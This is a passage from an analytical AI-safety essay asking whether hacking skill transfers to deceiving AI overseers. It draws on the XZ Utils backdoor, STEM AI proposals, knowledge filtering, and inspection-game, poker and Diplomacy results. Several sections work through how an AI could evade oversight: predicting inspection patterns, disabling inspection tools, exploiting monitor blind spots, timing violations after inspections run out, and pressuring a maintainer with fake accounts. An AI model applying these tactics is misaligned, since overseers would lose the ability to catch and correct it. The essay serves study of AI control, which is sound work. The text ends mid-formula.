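Mathematics alone would not have produced Herivel's guess, so the case shows that codebreaking can depend on understanding people. But Herivel was predicting what the operators would do, not trying to make them believe anything. They did not know he existed and did not change their habits in response to him. He also needed to be right about only a few operators, and it did not matter which, whereas someone deceiving a reviewer has to be right about that particular person.

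The Underhanded C Contest, which the computer scientist Scott Craver started in 2005, was closer to deception. Entrants wrote C programs that looked innocent to a careful reader but misbehaved, preferably in a way that would pass for an honest mistake if found. The 2008 task was to write a program that blacked out a rectangle in an image but secretly left its contents recoverable. John Meacham's winning entry used a file format that stores each pixel's colour as numbers in text, from 0 (darkest) to 255 (brightest). His program replaced every digit in the rectangle with a zero, so white changed from 255 to 000 while black stayed as 0. Both appear black on a screen, but anyone who opens the file as text can tell them apart by counting the zeros.

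Meacham needed to know how the file format worked and how the code would strike a reader, who would see digits turning into zeros and think this was how to make something black. A single trick worked on both the machine and the person, which is good evidence that the two kinds of knowledge can combine very closely. It is weaker evidence about deceiving people in general, because a programmer can predict how other programmers will read code by noticing how he reads it himself. An entrant also did not have to answer a suspicious reader's questions or keep a story consistent for months.

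The people behind the XZ Utils backdoor did have to keep up a deception. XZ Utils is a set of free data-compression tools found on most Linux systems. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending fixes to the project, which Lasse Collin maintained. In 2022 other accounts, which nobody has linked to real people, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to bring in another maintainer. Collin replied that the project was an unpaid hobby and mentioned long-term mental health problems. He gradually gave Jia Tan more responsibility, and by March 2023 Jia Tan was publishing new versions.

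In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two versions that contained a backdoor. The malicious code was hidden in files that looked like test data for the compression tools, where unreadable data is normal. A script that unpacked it was in the packages that Linux distributions download but not in the public code repository, where reviewers were more likely to look. On some systems, the backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key run commands through the remote-login program. When a testing tool reported memory errors from the backdoor, Jia Tan worked with people at the Linux distribution Fedora to fix them as if they came from an ordinary bug.

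Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, exposed the backdoor on 29 March 2024. He had noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual and using too much processing power, and had traced the delay to XZ Utils. Jia Tan had kept Collin's trust for more than two years. A technical side effect gave the operation away, but only because Freund investigated it.

The XZ Utils attack is the strongest real case for the one-skill view because its technical work and its deception depended on each other. The backdoor was useless until someone trusted Jia Tan to publish it, and the innocent explanation for the memory errors had to make sense to experts. In July 2026, an AI agent attempted something similar when it used fake accounts to pressure a maintainer. But nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, or whether the name belonged to one person. One member of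 a team could have written the backdoor while another wrote the emails, so the attack doesn't show that any one person had both skills.

### A false belief as a step in a plan

Another argument for a single skill comes from the psychology of deception. In 1983 Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children stories in which a character puts an object somewhere and leaves, and the object is moved while the character is away. They asked where the character would look for it on returning. None of the three- to four-year-olds answered correctly in both of two stories, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. To answer correctly, a child has to represent the character's belief while knowing it is false. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) report in *Understanding Large Language Models* that Wimmer and Perner thought deception requires this ability, because a deceiver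 makes another person's wrong belief a sub-goal of a plan.

If breaking software and deceiving overseers are one skill, much of deception is ordinary planning. A planner starts from a goal and works backwards through the conditions for reaching it. An agent that wants full control of a computer may first need to write to a protected part of memory, which may require learning an address. Similarly, an agent that wants a reviewer to approve a harmful change may first need her to believe that the change only makes logins faster, which may require a speed test that appears to confirm it. Creating that belief is an intermediate step in the agent's plan, just as writing to memory is in the first example.

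Two recent accounts of deception fit this picture. Shi and colleagues reserve the term "strategic deception" for systems that have an objective, represent misleading someone as a way to advance it, and choose their output on that basis. Only the second condition involves another mind. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) lists the capabilities needed for deception as perceiving the world and oneself, planning strategically, and carrying out the plan. A hacking agent needs all of these too. Language models are also trained on huge numbers of novels, arguments and accounts of fraud, from which they can learn what people believe and how others mislead them. On the one-skill view, practice on software improves a model's planning, the model has already learned about people from text, and it needs no new faculty to deceive them successfully.

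Wimmer and Perner's results limit this argument. A three-year-old can make a plan with a sub-goal, such as pushing a chair to a shelf and climbing up to reach a toy, but the three-year-olds in the study could not say where someone with a false belief would look. So planning does not require the ability to represent other people's beliefs, at least in children. Language models may be able to do both, but tests of their theory of mind have given mixed results.

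Even in a model that can both plan and predict people, how well it predicts people may limit how much better planning helps. Suppose a deception works only if the plan is sound, with probability a, and the agent correctly predicts how the overseer will react, with probability b. If these are independent, the chance of success is ab. Suppose practice on software raises a from 0.5 to 0.9. For an agent that is poor at predicting people, with b = 0.1, success rises from 5% to 9%, and no further improvement in planning could take it above 10%. For an agent with b = 0.8, the same practice raises success from 40% to 72%. How much hacking practice adds to deception could therefore depend on how well a model already understands people, so testing for transfer in a weak model and a strong one could produce opposite results.

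### Where the seeds came from

The seeds behind the NIST curves are a counterexample to the claim that reading people helps in security work. Jerry Solinas of the NSA reportedly generated them in 1997 and 1998. In *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda repeats an acquaintance's recollection that Solinas made a seed by hashing a sentence something like "Jerry deserves a raise," then lost the exact wording when his computer was replaced or upgraded. Solinas later tried every similar phrase he could think of, and none matched.

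In 2023, after Solinas had died, Valsorda offered $12,288 to anyone who could find the original inputs, or triple that if the winner gave the money to charity. He expected password crackers to be good at the search. He also reasoned about what Solinas had done. Only one hash in every few hundred gives a usable curve, so he thought Solinas had probably added a counter to the sentence and increased it until one worked. Valsorda warned that some details might be wrong because human memory is fallible.

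In October 2026 Anthropic published the answer in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026), an employee asked an internal research model to find out how the seeds were produced and gave it no hints. The model supposed that the original program had used a random number generator typical of the 1990s, and wrote a scanner that compared 34 possible arrangements of such generators with the published values. In several seeds, the top bits of every 32-bit block were zero, a pattern typical of lrand48, a generator in C standard libraries. The probability of this pattern appearing by chance was 1 in 5,810.

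The model then had to recover the generator's internal state. news.at's *P-256 und die NSA* explains that for one family of curves it could do this by trying the possibilities. For the five curves in Valsorda's challenge, the seeds preserved fewer bits of each output, so the model used lattice reduction, a method for reconstructing hidden numbers from partial information. It then ran the generator backwards to a starting value taken from a computer's clock. The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, was the 1,842nd candidate from a run that began on 16 August 1997.

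The recovered states reproduced all 160 bits of each seed, which rules out luck. A 32-bit clock value has about 4.3 billion possibilities, so even with 10,000 candidates from each, the generator could produce only about 4 × 10^13 of the roughly 10^48 possible 160-bit strings. The whole search took the model less than half an hour. Infobae reports that Valsorda confirmed the result and that the $36,864 prize will go to charity. The origin of one other seed, for the curve B-163, is still unknown.

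The people hashing sentences could not have succeeded with any amount of computing, because these seeds were not hashes of sentences. Their p in the retry formula was zero. They looked in the wrong place because they followed the story about Solinas, and a search that mostly ignored him found the answer in the numbers.

A defender of the one-skill view could reply that the searchers relied on a second-hand memory of a joke rather than insight into a person, and that a better judge of people might have trusted that memory less. The model also began by guessing that a programmer in the 1990s would use a common generator and start it from the clock. Like Herivel's, this was a guess about what people usually do when they are not taking much trouble.

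The reply has some merit, but the model's guess was about the habits of a whole profession, not one man's thinking, and the model could immediately test it against the published numbers. Herivel could also test his guess, by looking for bunching on the grid. Guesses about people are very useful in security work when an easy, impersonal test can rule out the wrong ones. An agent guessing what a reviewer believes usually has no such test, so skill at combining guesses with tests may not help it much.

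### Shared skill or two skills in one job

Some of these cases show only that certain jobs need both skills. An ambulance driver has to drive well and give first aid, but driving lessons do not teach first aid. Evidence of transfer would have to show that practice at breaking systems made someone better at reading or misleading people. Herivel had been at Bletchley Park for only a few weeks when he had his idea, so his sense of how tired people behave can hardly have come from long practice with ciphers. He learned there how Enigma worked, which allowed him to work out what a tired operator would give away.

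Other security work does not involve reading people. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES with fewer rounds of scrambling. These attacks exploit mathematics rather than an operator's habits, so a model could become very good at finding them without learning anything new about the people who watch it.

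The evidence for a shared skill is stronger for planning and for finding gaps in written procedures. An agent that has learned to look for the assumptions a login system depends on can do the same with an approval process, and an organisation that follows its rules mechanically may be almost as vulnerable as a program. The evidence is much weaker for gaining and keeping one person's trust. Jia Tan did this for years, but nothing in the XZ case suggests that the ability came from writing backdoors.

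Even if breaking software and deceiving people are separate skills, an AI system that has both could be nearly as dangerous as if they were one. A human attacker who is good with code but bad with people has to recruit help, and every accomplice could make a mistake or reveal the plan. A language model trained on both code and human conversation may need no accomplice, even if practice at one skill never improved the other.

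## The case that an AI can be built to have one without the other

Language models learn about both code and people because developers train them on text about both. Some AI safety researchers have proposed building systems that learn a lot about the physical world or mathematics and as little as possible about minds. On their view, it matters less whether skill at breaking software and skill at deceiving overseers naturally go together. A developer who could keep an AI very bad at predicting its overseers could let its planning improve freely, because even a well-reasoned plan to deceive them would usually fail.

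### An AI that does not model minds

Yudkowsky's version of the idea is the "behaviorist genie". A genie here is an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, defines the behaviorist kind as one that models minds in no more detail than an approved class of models allows. Such an AI could understand materials and machines extremely well, perhaps well enough to do something very important, but understand its programmers too crudely to manipulate them.

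Arbital describes two ways to limit how an AI models minds. The AI could examine its own modelling problems, notice when one starts to involve modelling a mind, and switch to an approved model. Alternatively, designers could use only algorithms they understand, rule out self-improvement, and shape the AI's abilities so that it is poor at modelling people.

Either way, someone or something has to recognise when the AI is modelling a person, including when it models something that people partly affect. Traffic on a computer network, for example, depends on when staff arrive and what they do during the day. Human monitors could approve each new subject before the AI studies it, but if the AI started on a new subject involving people every second, the monitors would have to make 86,400 decisions a day.

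A commenter on the entry doubts that the restriction would gain much. The commenter argues that if developers could control an AI only while it didn't think about people, something would be deeply wrong with it and would probably cause trouble some other way. This is a good objection to relying on the restriction alone, but an AI with an unnoticed bad disposition would still do less harm if it were poor at hiding it.

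### The independent audit

Kumar and Garrabrant, then researchers at DeepMind and MIRI, argue in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) that knowledge of people also makes an AI's work harder to check. They imagine an advanced AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its developers are not sure it is safe, so they first run it on data from an invented city, then on data from stranger ones. Each time, the design looks reasonable and comes with arguments and measurements in its favour. The developers then have to decide whether to run the AI on the real city and build what it proposes.

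Kumar and Garrabrant would more readily trust an AI's design for a city's transit system if the AI had produced it without modelling people. The developers want a good design, but they can only check whether it looks good to them. A design that looks good probably is good if the AI knows about transit but nothing about the developers. An AI that also knows about the developers may have found a design that appeals to them more than it serves the city.

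Some invented numbers show the size this effect could have. Suppose that half of an AI's designs are good, and that reviewers approve 95% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. The share of approved designs that are good is then

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20)

or about 83%. Now suppose that the AI has learned what the reviewers look for, and that they approve 90% of its bad designs. The share falls to 51%, so their approval tells them almost nothing, although they are checking as carefully as before.

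Kumar and Garrabrant say the reviewers have lost an independent audit. They compare it to an exam, which measures a student's knowledge fairly well if she has studied the subject, but mainly measures her ability to pass exams if she has studied past papers.

Removing models of people would only partly restore the audit's reliability. Developers who reject a flawed design will change the AI and try again, and after enough rounds they may end up with a version whose flaws they don't notice. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure toward unnoticed flaws to be weaker, because it acts only when people inspect and rebuild the AI, not throughout the AI's own search for a design.

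They also think a good psychological model of people would make it much easier for an AI to act against people's wishes, whether by hacking into supposedly secure systems, hiding its intentions and activity, or manipulating people outright. This complicates the separation, because the same ability to work out what mistakes people might make and which loopholes they might overlook would help with all three. Herivel reasoned this way when he made his guess about tired Enigma operators.

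If they are right, knowledge of people helps an AI break into systems, even if practice at breaking into systems teaches it nothing about people. An AI without that knowledge would be worse at both intrusion and deception. That is good if the worry is an AI that attacks its own developers, but it is a drawback for a developer who wants the AI to find flaws so that someone can fix them. Kumar and Garrabrant do not estimate how much ability would be lost, and the loss probably varies a lot with the task. The AI should be almost as good at attacking the mathematics of a cipher, but considerably worse at guessing passwords.

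### STEM AI

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a training plan based on the same idea. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools (methods for examining a model's internal workings) to make sure its reasoning covered nothing else. Hubinger expects such a model to be much less able to trick people. Some vulnerability research would suit the plan, because software can detect a crash without human judgment.

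Hubinger also sees weaknesses in the STEM AI proposal. A model restricted to its assigned problems might build a second model without that restriction. The most capable STEM AIs would probably also develop goals that conflict with people's, unless the restriction prevented it. And a STEM AI could not help with research on aligning other AI systems with human wishes, because that research requires thinking about humans. It might therefore help people build more powerful AI without making that AI any safer.

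Garrabrant later gave a different reason for the separation in a conversation with Rohin Shah of DeepMind, published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021). He said that the main danger depends on which kinds of thinking overseers can tell apart. After twenty years of work, they might be able to distinguish a model thinking about physics from one thinking about people. He had no hope that they could distinguish a highly capable model that thinks about people for a legitimate purpose from one that is trying to manipulate them. A ban on all modelling of people would then be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation.

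Shah mostly agreed that STEM AI would be safer for systems somewhat smarter than humans, because an AI cannot successfully turn on people without modelling them. Shah was much more afraid of STEM AI systems that were far more capable. If such a system had goals, it might want more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about people, and it might learn very quickly. Garrabrant did not want anyone to rely on STEM AI forever.

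### How knowledge of people gets back in

Tasks reveal something about whoever set them. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that a transit system is for human passengers, and that even an abstract puzzle reveals something about its designer. Source code must reveal far more, because its comments, names and change history show what the programmers were trying to do and sometimes where they were unsure.

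Overseeing an AI can also teach it about people. In the 2021 conversation, Garrabrant and Shah agreed that feedback on how an AI reached its answer would teach it more about people than feedback on the answer alone. Shah guessed that feedback on reasoning might multiply the information about people in a physics system by ten, but add perhaps 1% in a system for sales or marketing, and said that the ten was made up. A developer could avoid giving a hacking agent this extra information by training it only on whether its exploits worked. But the developer would then lose another safety measure, the chance to correct bad reasoning that led to a working exploit.

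The restriction would also make an AI less useful, because people don't spell out everything they want in a request. Picking the one behaviour a user wants out of about a million takes 20 bits of information, each of which halves the remaining possibilities. Much of that information is about what people want, and an AI that has enough of it understands people fairly well. An AI without it would be limited to tasks with an exact goal, such as making a program crash. Even a security agent usually has to understand more than its goal, including which machines its client wouldn't want it to touch.

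Shah pointed to AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as proof that an AI can do superhuman scientific work without knowing about people. But Shah thought an AI that reasons well across all of science was unlikely to be trained that way, because learning to reason from humans is much easier. That prediction looks right today, since the strongest general systems learned from human writing.

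A reader of the conversation suggested, as a compromise, an AI with the social understanding of a five-year-old and unlimited skill with physical things. This resembles Arbital's approved class of models. But the AI's social understanding would have to be more limited than that to prevent all deception, because Wimmer and Perner found that many children of about that age already understand false beliefs.

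Another reader asked why AI companies would use any of these methods instead of whatever gave the best results soonest and most cheaply. The reader added that regulators would have trouble forcing them to, because the differences between training methods are so technical. Shah replied that both speakers knew about these incentives, and expected Garrabrant to say that any plan would involve some hard step. That is a fair reply from someone who thinks every plan is unlikely to work, but it does not make this plan more likely to work. A restriction that reduces performance this much could last if all the leading developers accepted it, or if one of them were far enough ahead to accept the loss. Companies that sell general assistants have little reason to accept it, because understanding what people want is a large part of the product.

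### Removing knowledge from models trained on human text

None of the three proposals describes the leading models of 2026. Kumar and Garrabrant gave human text and video as an example of training data that makes an AI likely to model people, and the leading models are trained on enormous amounts of both. Developers then train them further on human judgements. The agents that find flaws in software run on the same models. To separate the skills now, a developer would have to filter material about people out of the training data or remove what a model has learned about them.

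Filtering works well for narrower subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to produce models that were capable in biology but not in medicine. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous abilities because their models, with at most 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show any. A classifier marked the medical tokens in the training text. The researchers then either hid those tokens from the model or left them visible but didn't train the model to predict them.

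The largest model trained with hidden tokens predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only about a 30-fold cut in computing power. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored around chance, but they did not get noticeably worse at biology or other subjects. The effect was stronger in larger models, which is encouraging for using the method on even larger ones.

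In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also periodically trained the model to get worse at predicting it. At a billion parameters, restoring the lost knowledge took over 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a technique that confines knowledge of a subject to a small part of the model during training. Developers can then give trusted users the full model and everyone else a version with that part removed.

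Removing knowledge after training, known as unlearning, is less reliable. Rathi and Radford cite several studies in which a few steps of further training brought the knowledge back. In their own tests, filtering resisted such attempts ten times better than a leading unlearning method. Removing one skill can also damage others. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) tested ways to remove either programming or mathematics from a model while keeping the other. The best method worked well, but another made the model produce nonsense after cutting only 0.01% of its neurons to remove programming.

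No one seems to have published a test of removing knowledge of people from a model while keeping its technical skill. Medical knowledge is much easier to remove because medicine has its own vocabulary and journals, while beliefs and intentions appear in almost everything people write. A model can also learn from small remnants. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from scraps of it in English documents.

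The closest experiment damaged models' theory of mind after training. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for the parameters that mattered most for false-belief stories, excluded those that also mattered for language in general, and overwrote the remaining ones. Changing a few thousandths of one percent of Qwen2.5-7B's parameters cut its average theory-of-mind score from 67% to 43%. Across the models, scores also fell in most subjects on a broad knowledge test, but high school mathematics scores fell less and sometimes rose.

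The damage affected more than reasoning about beliefs, so the result looks only a little like the separation that the proposals call for. Scores also fell on stories in which nobody was mistaken about anything, and most of the models got worse at repeating a passage word for word. Wu and colleagues trace the effect to how these models encode word positions. They tried many amounts of damage and reported the one that hurt theory of mind most, which makes the effect look larger.

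Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, took 20 models and switched off the units whose responses to stories about mental states differed most from their responses to comparison stories. The models got worse at theory of mind and at working out what speakers mean beyond their literal words, with no clear loss on basic language tests. In the models the researchers tested further, the ability to keep track of objects as a text describes changes to them fell by a similar amount. Neither this team nor Wu and colleagues tested programming. But finding a memory error requires following what a program has stored, moved and deleted, which seems to be much the same kind of tracking, so switching off these units might also make a model worse at understanding programs.

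## Does worst-case reasoning work against an opponent who adapts?

Removing an AI's knowledge of people protects its overseers only if the AI needs that knowledge to deceive them. Worst-case reasoning doesn't involve predicting what an opponent will do, so an AI that understood nothing about its overseers might still plan for every response they could make. Game theory shows when such a plan works, and researchers have tested much of the theory by building AI systems that play poker and the board game Diplomacy.

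### Assuming that the enemy knows the system

In the nineteenth century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key becomes public. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later summarized this as "the enemy knows the system". Designers follow this principle because a design is hard to keep secret and expensive to replace. An enemy can learn the design by capturing just one of the thousands of machines that use it, but the users can change the key every day.

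The principle also lets designers estimate how long an attack would take. Suppose a cipher has a 128-bit key, and an attacker who knows the whole design can do no better than try every key. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 keys, so at a trillion tries a second the search would take about 10^19 years. Such an estimate holds only if there is no better attack, and that assumption can fail, as it did when Claude found better attacks on HAWK.

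An overseer can reason about an AI in the same way. She assumes that it has read the monitor's instructions and knows what every log records, then asks what would still stop it. She could, for example, check a random sample of its actions, chosen only after it has acted. The AI may know how often she checks, but it cannot know which actions she will pick, so her random choices serve the same purpose as the key.

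### What the maximin strategy guarantees

Game theory has an exact version of worst-case reasoning. For each of her strategies, a player works out the worst result her opponent could cause. Her maximin strategy is the one whose worst result is best. It may be a mixed strategy, in which she chooses between actions at random with fixed probabilities.

In 1928 von Neumann proved a theorem about two-player zero-sum games, in which whatever one player wins the other loses. Let u(x, y) be the first player's average winnings when she uses strategy x and her opponent uses y. If each player has a finite number of actions, then

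max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y) = v

The number v is the value of the game. The left side is the most the first player can guarantee herself, and the middle expression is the least her opponent can hold her to. Because the two are equal, a player who uses her maximin strategy averages at least v against any opponent, however clever or quick to adapt. This holds even if she publishes her strategy, as long as her random choices stay secret.

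In rock-paper-scissors, the maximin strategy is to play each move a third of the time. An opponent who studied a thousand rounds would gain nothing, because there is no pattern to find. But the strategy also fails to beat a player who always chooses rock. Exploiting that habit requires predicting that it will continue, and the prediction can be wrong. Brown and Sandholm (2019), two computer scientists who build poker-playing AI, point out that switching to paper would beat such a player but create a new weakness, since the opponent could switch too.

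### An inspection game

Oversight is not a zero-sum game, because an inspection uses the overseer's resources without benefiting the AI. Game theorists study such situations as inspection games. According to *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995), the subject began in the 1960s with the analysis of arms control. It now covers many fields where someone has to check that others follow rules.

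The numbers in this example are invented. A violator gains 1 if nobody inspects and loses 9 if the overseer catches it. The overseer loses 1 by inspecting but prevents a loss of 10.

| | The violator behaves | The violator breaks the rules |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer inspects | Overseer −1, violator 0 | Overseer −1, violator −9 |
| The overseer does not inspect | Overseer 0, violator 0 | Overseer −10, violator +1 |

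No fixed choice is stable for both players. If the overseer always inspected, the violator would behave, and she would be wasting her money. If she stopped, it would start breaking the rules. So each player has to be unpredictable. If the overseer inspects with probability p, a violation brings on average

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−9) = 1 − 10p

which is zero when p is 10%. If the violator breaks the rules with probability q, an overseer who does not inspect loses 10q on average, against 1 if she does. These are equal when q is 10%. With both rates at 10%, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, which is what game theorists mean by a Nash equilibrium. The violator's average gain is zero, exactly what it would get by behaving. The overseer loses 1 on average.

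The violator's maximin strategy is never to break the rules, because following them always yields 0 and any violation risks a loss of 9. An AI that was excellent at worst-case reasoning but knew nothing else about its overseer would therefore follow the rules.

In this game, the violator can gain on average only by predicting when the overseer will inspect less often than the equilibrium rate of 10%, and for that it needs a model of her. Suppose she inspects on 12.5% of days from Monday to Thursday but never on Fridays. Her average over the working week is still 10%, so a violator that picks days at random gains nothing on average. One that has noticed the pattern gains 1 every Friday.

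The model can be very simple, though. If the overseer inspected on 10% of Fridays, the chance of seeing no inspection on 29 Fridays in a row would be under 5%, so an agent that saw none for seven months could be fairly confident of the pattern. It would not need to know why she takes Fridays off, and it could behave perfectly while it counted. An agent that takes thousands of actions a day could collect as many observations in minutes.

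Munich's ticket inspectors had a similar problem. In the model in *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), the equilibrium rate of ticket checks is the fare divided by the fine, and fines should exactly cover the cost of the inspectors. Munich's actual rate was about right, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check any tickets. Recognising inspectors helped the fare dodgers predict checks, but it required much less than understanding what the inspectors believed.

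The overseer can also use worst-case reasoning. Her maximin strategy is to inspect every time, which limits her loss to 1 whatever the violator does. She can often do much better by announcing an inspection rate and committing to it, which is called inspector leadership. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives general conditions under which this helps, and the example meets them. If she credibly commits to inspecting 11% of the time, a violator loses 0.1 on average by violating, so one that cares only about these payoffs will comply. Her average loss falls from 1 to 0.11, and as with a good cipher, she loses nothing by revealing the method.

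The saving is risky because an overseer who inspected 11% of the time would lose about 9 on average if the violator broke the rules anyway. The announced rate works only if she is roughly right about what the violator stands to gain and lose, which may be hard to find out for an AI. Inspecting everything doesn't require that knowledge. Worst-case reasoning protects the overseer at a known loss, which she can reduce if she understands the AI's incentives.

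### When the payoffs change

If a violator gains g from an undetected violation and loses l if caught, the equilibrium inspection rate is g / (g + l). If an inspection costs c and prevents a loss of L, the equilibrium violation rate is c / L. Each side's rate therefore depends only on the other side's payoffs. With g = 1, raising the penalty l from 9 to 99 cuts the inspection rate from 10% to 1%, but violations stay at 10% because the overseer responds to the harsher penalty by inspecting less. Similarly, Kirstein finds in an inspection game about doping in sport that harsher punishment does not make athletes more likely to comply. An overseer who commits to an inspection rate in advance does benefit from the harsher penalty, because she can deter violations with about a tenth as many inspections.

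An AI might also have less to lose than the example assumes. Suppose it expects its developer to replace it soon, so behaving is worth −5 to it instead of 0. The overseer would then have to inspect 60% of the time to deter it. If behaving were worth −10, worse than getting caught, no inspection rate would deter it, and its maximin strategy would be to break the rules.

Sabotage has the same effect, because an agent that can switch off the inspections is certain to gain 1 from a violation. An agent using worst-case reasoning would therefore now choose to violate. Attackers who reason this way have good reason to disable an overseer's tools rather than deceive her.

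Inspections can also miss violations. If an inspection catches only half of them, the overseer needs to inspect 20% of the time to deter them. Avenhaus derives a limit on the share of violations that inspections can miss and still deter, even if the inspector checks everything. In this example, the share must be below 90%, but a blind spot could exceed that. If the overseer notices only 1% of violations of some kind, an AI that commits one gains 0.9 on average even when she inspects every time. To exploit the blind spot, the AI has to know about it, and finding it may take either a good understanding of people or many attempts.

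Having a fixed number of inspections can let a violator profit even when the overseer plays perfectly. In the games that von Stengel studies, the overseer spreads her inspections over a longer period, and the violator sees each one happen. Once she has used the last one, the violator can break the rules without risk. Suppose she has one inspection for ten days, the gain and loss are still 1 and 9, and the violator wants to break the rules once. By von Stengel's formula, the violator gains 9/19 on average, or about 0.47, even though the average inspection rate is still 10%. The overseer could avoid this by deciding independently each day whether to inspect, as in the first version of the game, or by hiding how many inspections she has left.

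### Poker

Poker is a much larger test of the same theory. Brown and Sandholm (2017) built a program called Libratus to play no-limit Texas hold'em against one opponent. Each player has hidden cards and can bet almost any amount, so the game has about 10^161 decision points, far too many to solve exactly. Libratus first solved a simplified version that treated similar hands and similar bets as the same. It played against itself, calculated how much more each alternative action would have won, and made the better actions more likely in later games. It used no records of human play.

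During a real hand, Libratus worked out a more detailed strategy for the rest of that hand. Earlier programs had done this by assuming that the opponent would keep to the simplified strategy, and an opponent could exploit that prediction by playing differently. Libratus instead looked for a strategy that would leave the opponent no better off than before, whatever cards she held and however she played. Such methods had existed for about three years, but they had done worse in direct play than the riskier ones until Brown and Sandholm improved them. In their version, if the program's estimates of what each hand is worth are off by at most Δ, a perfect opponent can gain at most 2Δ more than she could against the best possible strategy for that part of the game.

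In January 2017 the poker program Libratus played 120,000 hands against four top professionals over 20 days. It won by a large margin, averaging 0.147 big blinds per hand (a big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the scale of the game). The professionals adapted to Libratus as they played. When they made bets that its simplified version of the game left out, it used those bets to decide which gaps in its own strategy to fill, but it did not model the players' habits.

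Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, played against five opponents at once. With more than two players, von Neumann's guarantee no longer holds. Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem with a game in which players each choose a place on a ring and want to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, and there are infinitely many. If each player works out an equilibrium separately, they will probably not end up evenly spaced.

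Pluribus still beat professional poker players even though its strategy was fixed. Over 12 days it played 10,000 hands against professionals who had each won more than $1 million, five at a time from a group of 13. It won an average of about 0.048 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 0.025. The professionals could follow how each player behaved throughout the experiment because everyone kept the same alias.

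Twelve days may not have been long enough for people to find its weaknesses. Brown and Sandholm note that AI systems beat top players at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, but people learned to beat them with more experience. They suggest this may be because the training methods did not guarantee an equilibrium. A fixed strategy that beats its current opponents may still lose once they have studied it.

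Poker programs also bluff, and they can do so without understanding people largely because the rules limit what an opponent can find out. Before each bet, Pluribus works out what it would do with every hand it could be holding, so that the bet reveals as little as possible about its actual cards. An opponent could know exactly how often it bluffs and still not know whether it is bluffing now, and cannot demand to see the cards or ask why it bet so much. A reviewer can inspect a suspicious code change and ask the agent to explain it. The agent also has to convince her that the change is harmless, since uncertainty alone may be enough for her to reject it.

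### Diplomacy

An agent that needs a reviewer's approval depends on her cooperation, and Diplomacy players depend on one another in a similar way. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, and according to *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), the game's designers intended that nobody could win without help. Players normally negotiate between turns, but in the "no-press" version they can communicate only through their moves.

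*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a Diplomacy program that Facebook researchers trained from scratch by having it play against itself. They first tested it on a two-player version of the game, France against Austria. Top players of this version could practise against DORA as much as they wanted before the games counted. DORA still averaged 78% over 26 games, after a correction for luck.

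Yet when Bakhtin and colleagues kept DORA fixed and trained another program only to defeat it, that program won 90.5% of the time. Letting DORA search for extra moves during play reduced this only to 85.8%. The attacking program started from a copy of DORA's own networks, so it was the enemy that Kerckhoffs told designers to expect. The minimax theorem's guarantee applies to an exact maximin strategy. A program that only approximates one can beat the best humans and still lose badly to an opponent that has a copy to practise on. The same may be true of an AI monitor that performs very well in ordinary tests.

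The seven-player game went differently. If all seven programs were equally good, each would average a score of about 14.3%. A single DORA averaged 11% against six copies of SearchBot, a strong earlier program trained on human games, and 22.8% against six copies of a weaker program that imitated people. In the reverse test, a single SearchBot averaged only 1.1% against six DORAs. DORA played very well with copies of itself, but it had learned ways of cooperating that others did not share. Even against six DORAs from a separate training run, a single DORA scored only between 3% and 8%.

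This is because a support order has to match the attack it supports exactly. Two allies can attack the same province in several equally good ways, but if each expects a different one, the attack fails. The right choice depends on what the other players do, as it does when choosing which side of the road to drive on, and worst-case reasoning does not tell a newcomer which option the others use.

Human data fixed much of this. Bakhtin and colleagues trained another version that started from networks trained on human games and kept using those networks to propose candidate moves. Its average score against six SearchBots was 36.3%, more than three times DORA's.

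A later program, Diplodocus, used human play more directly. In Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, the researchers first trained a model to imitate people. During planning, each player in the program's calculations then tried to maximise

u − λD

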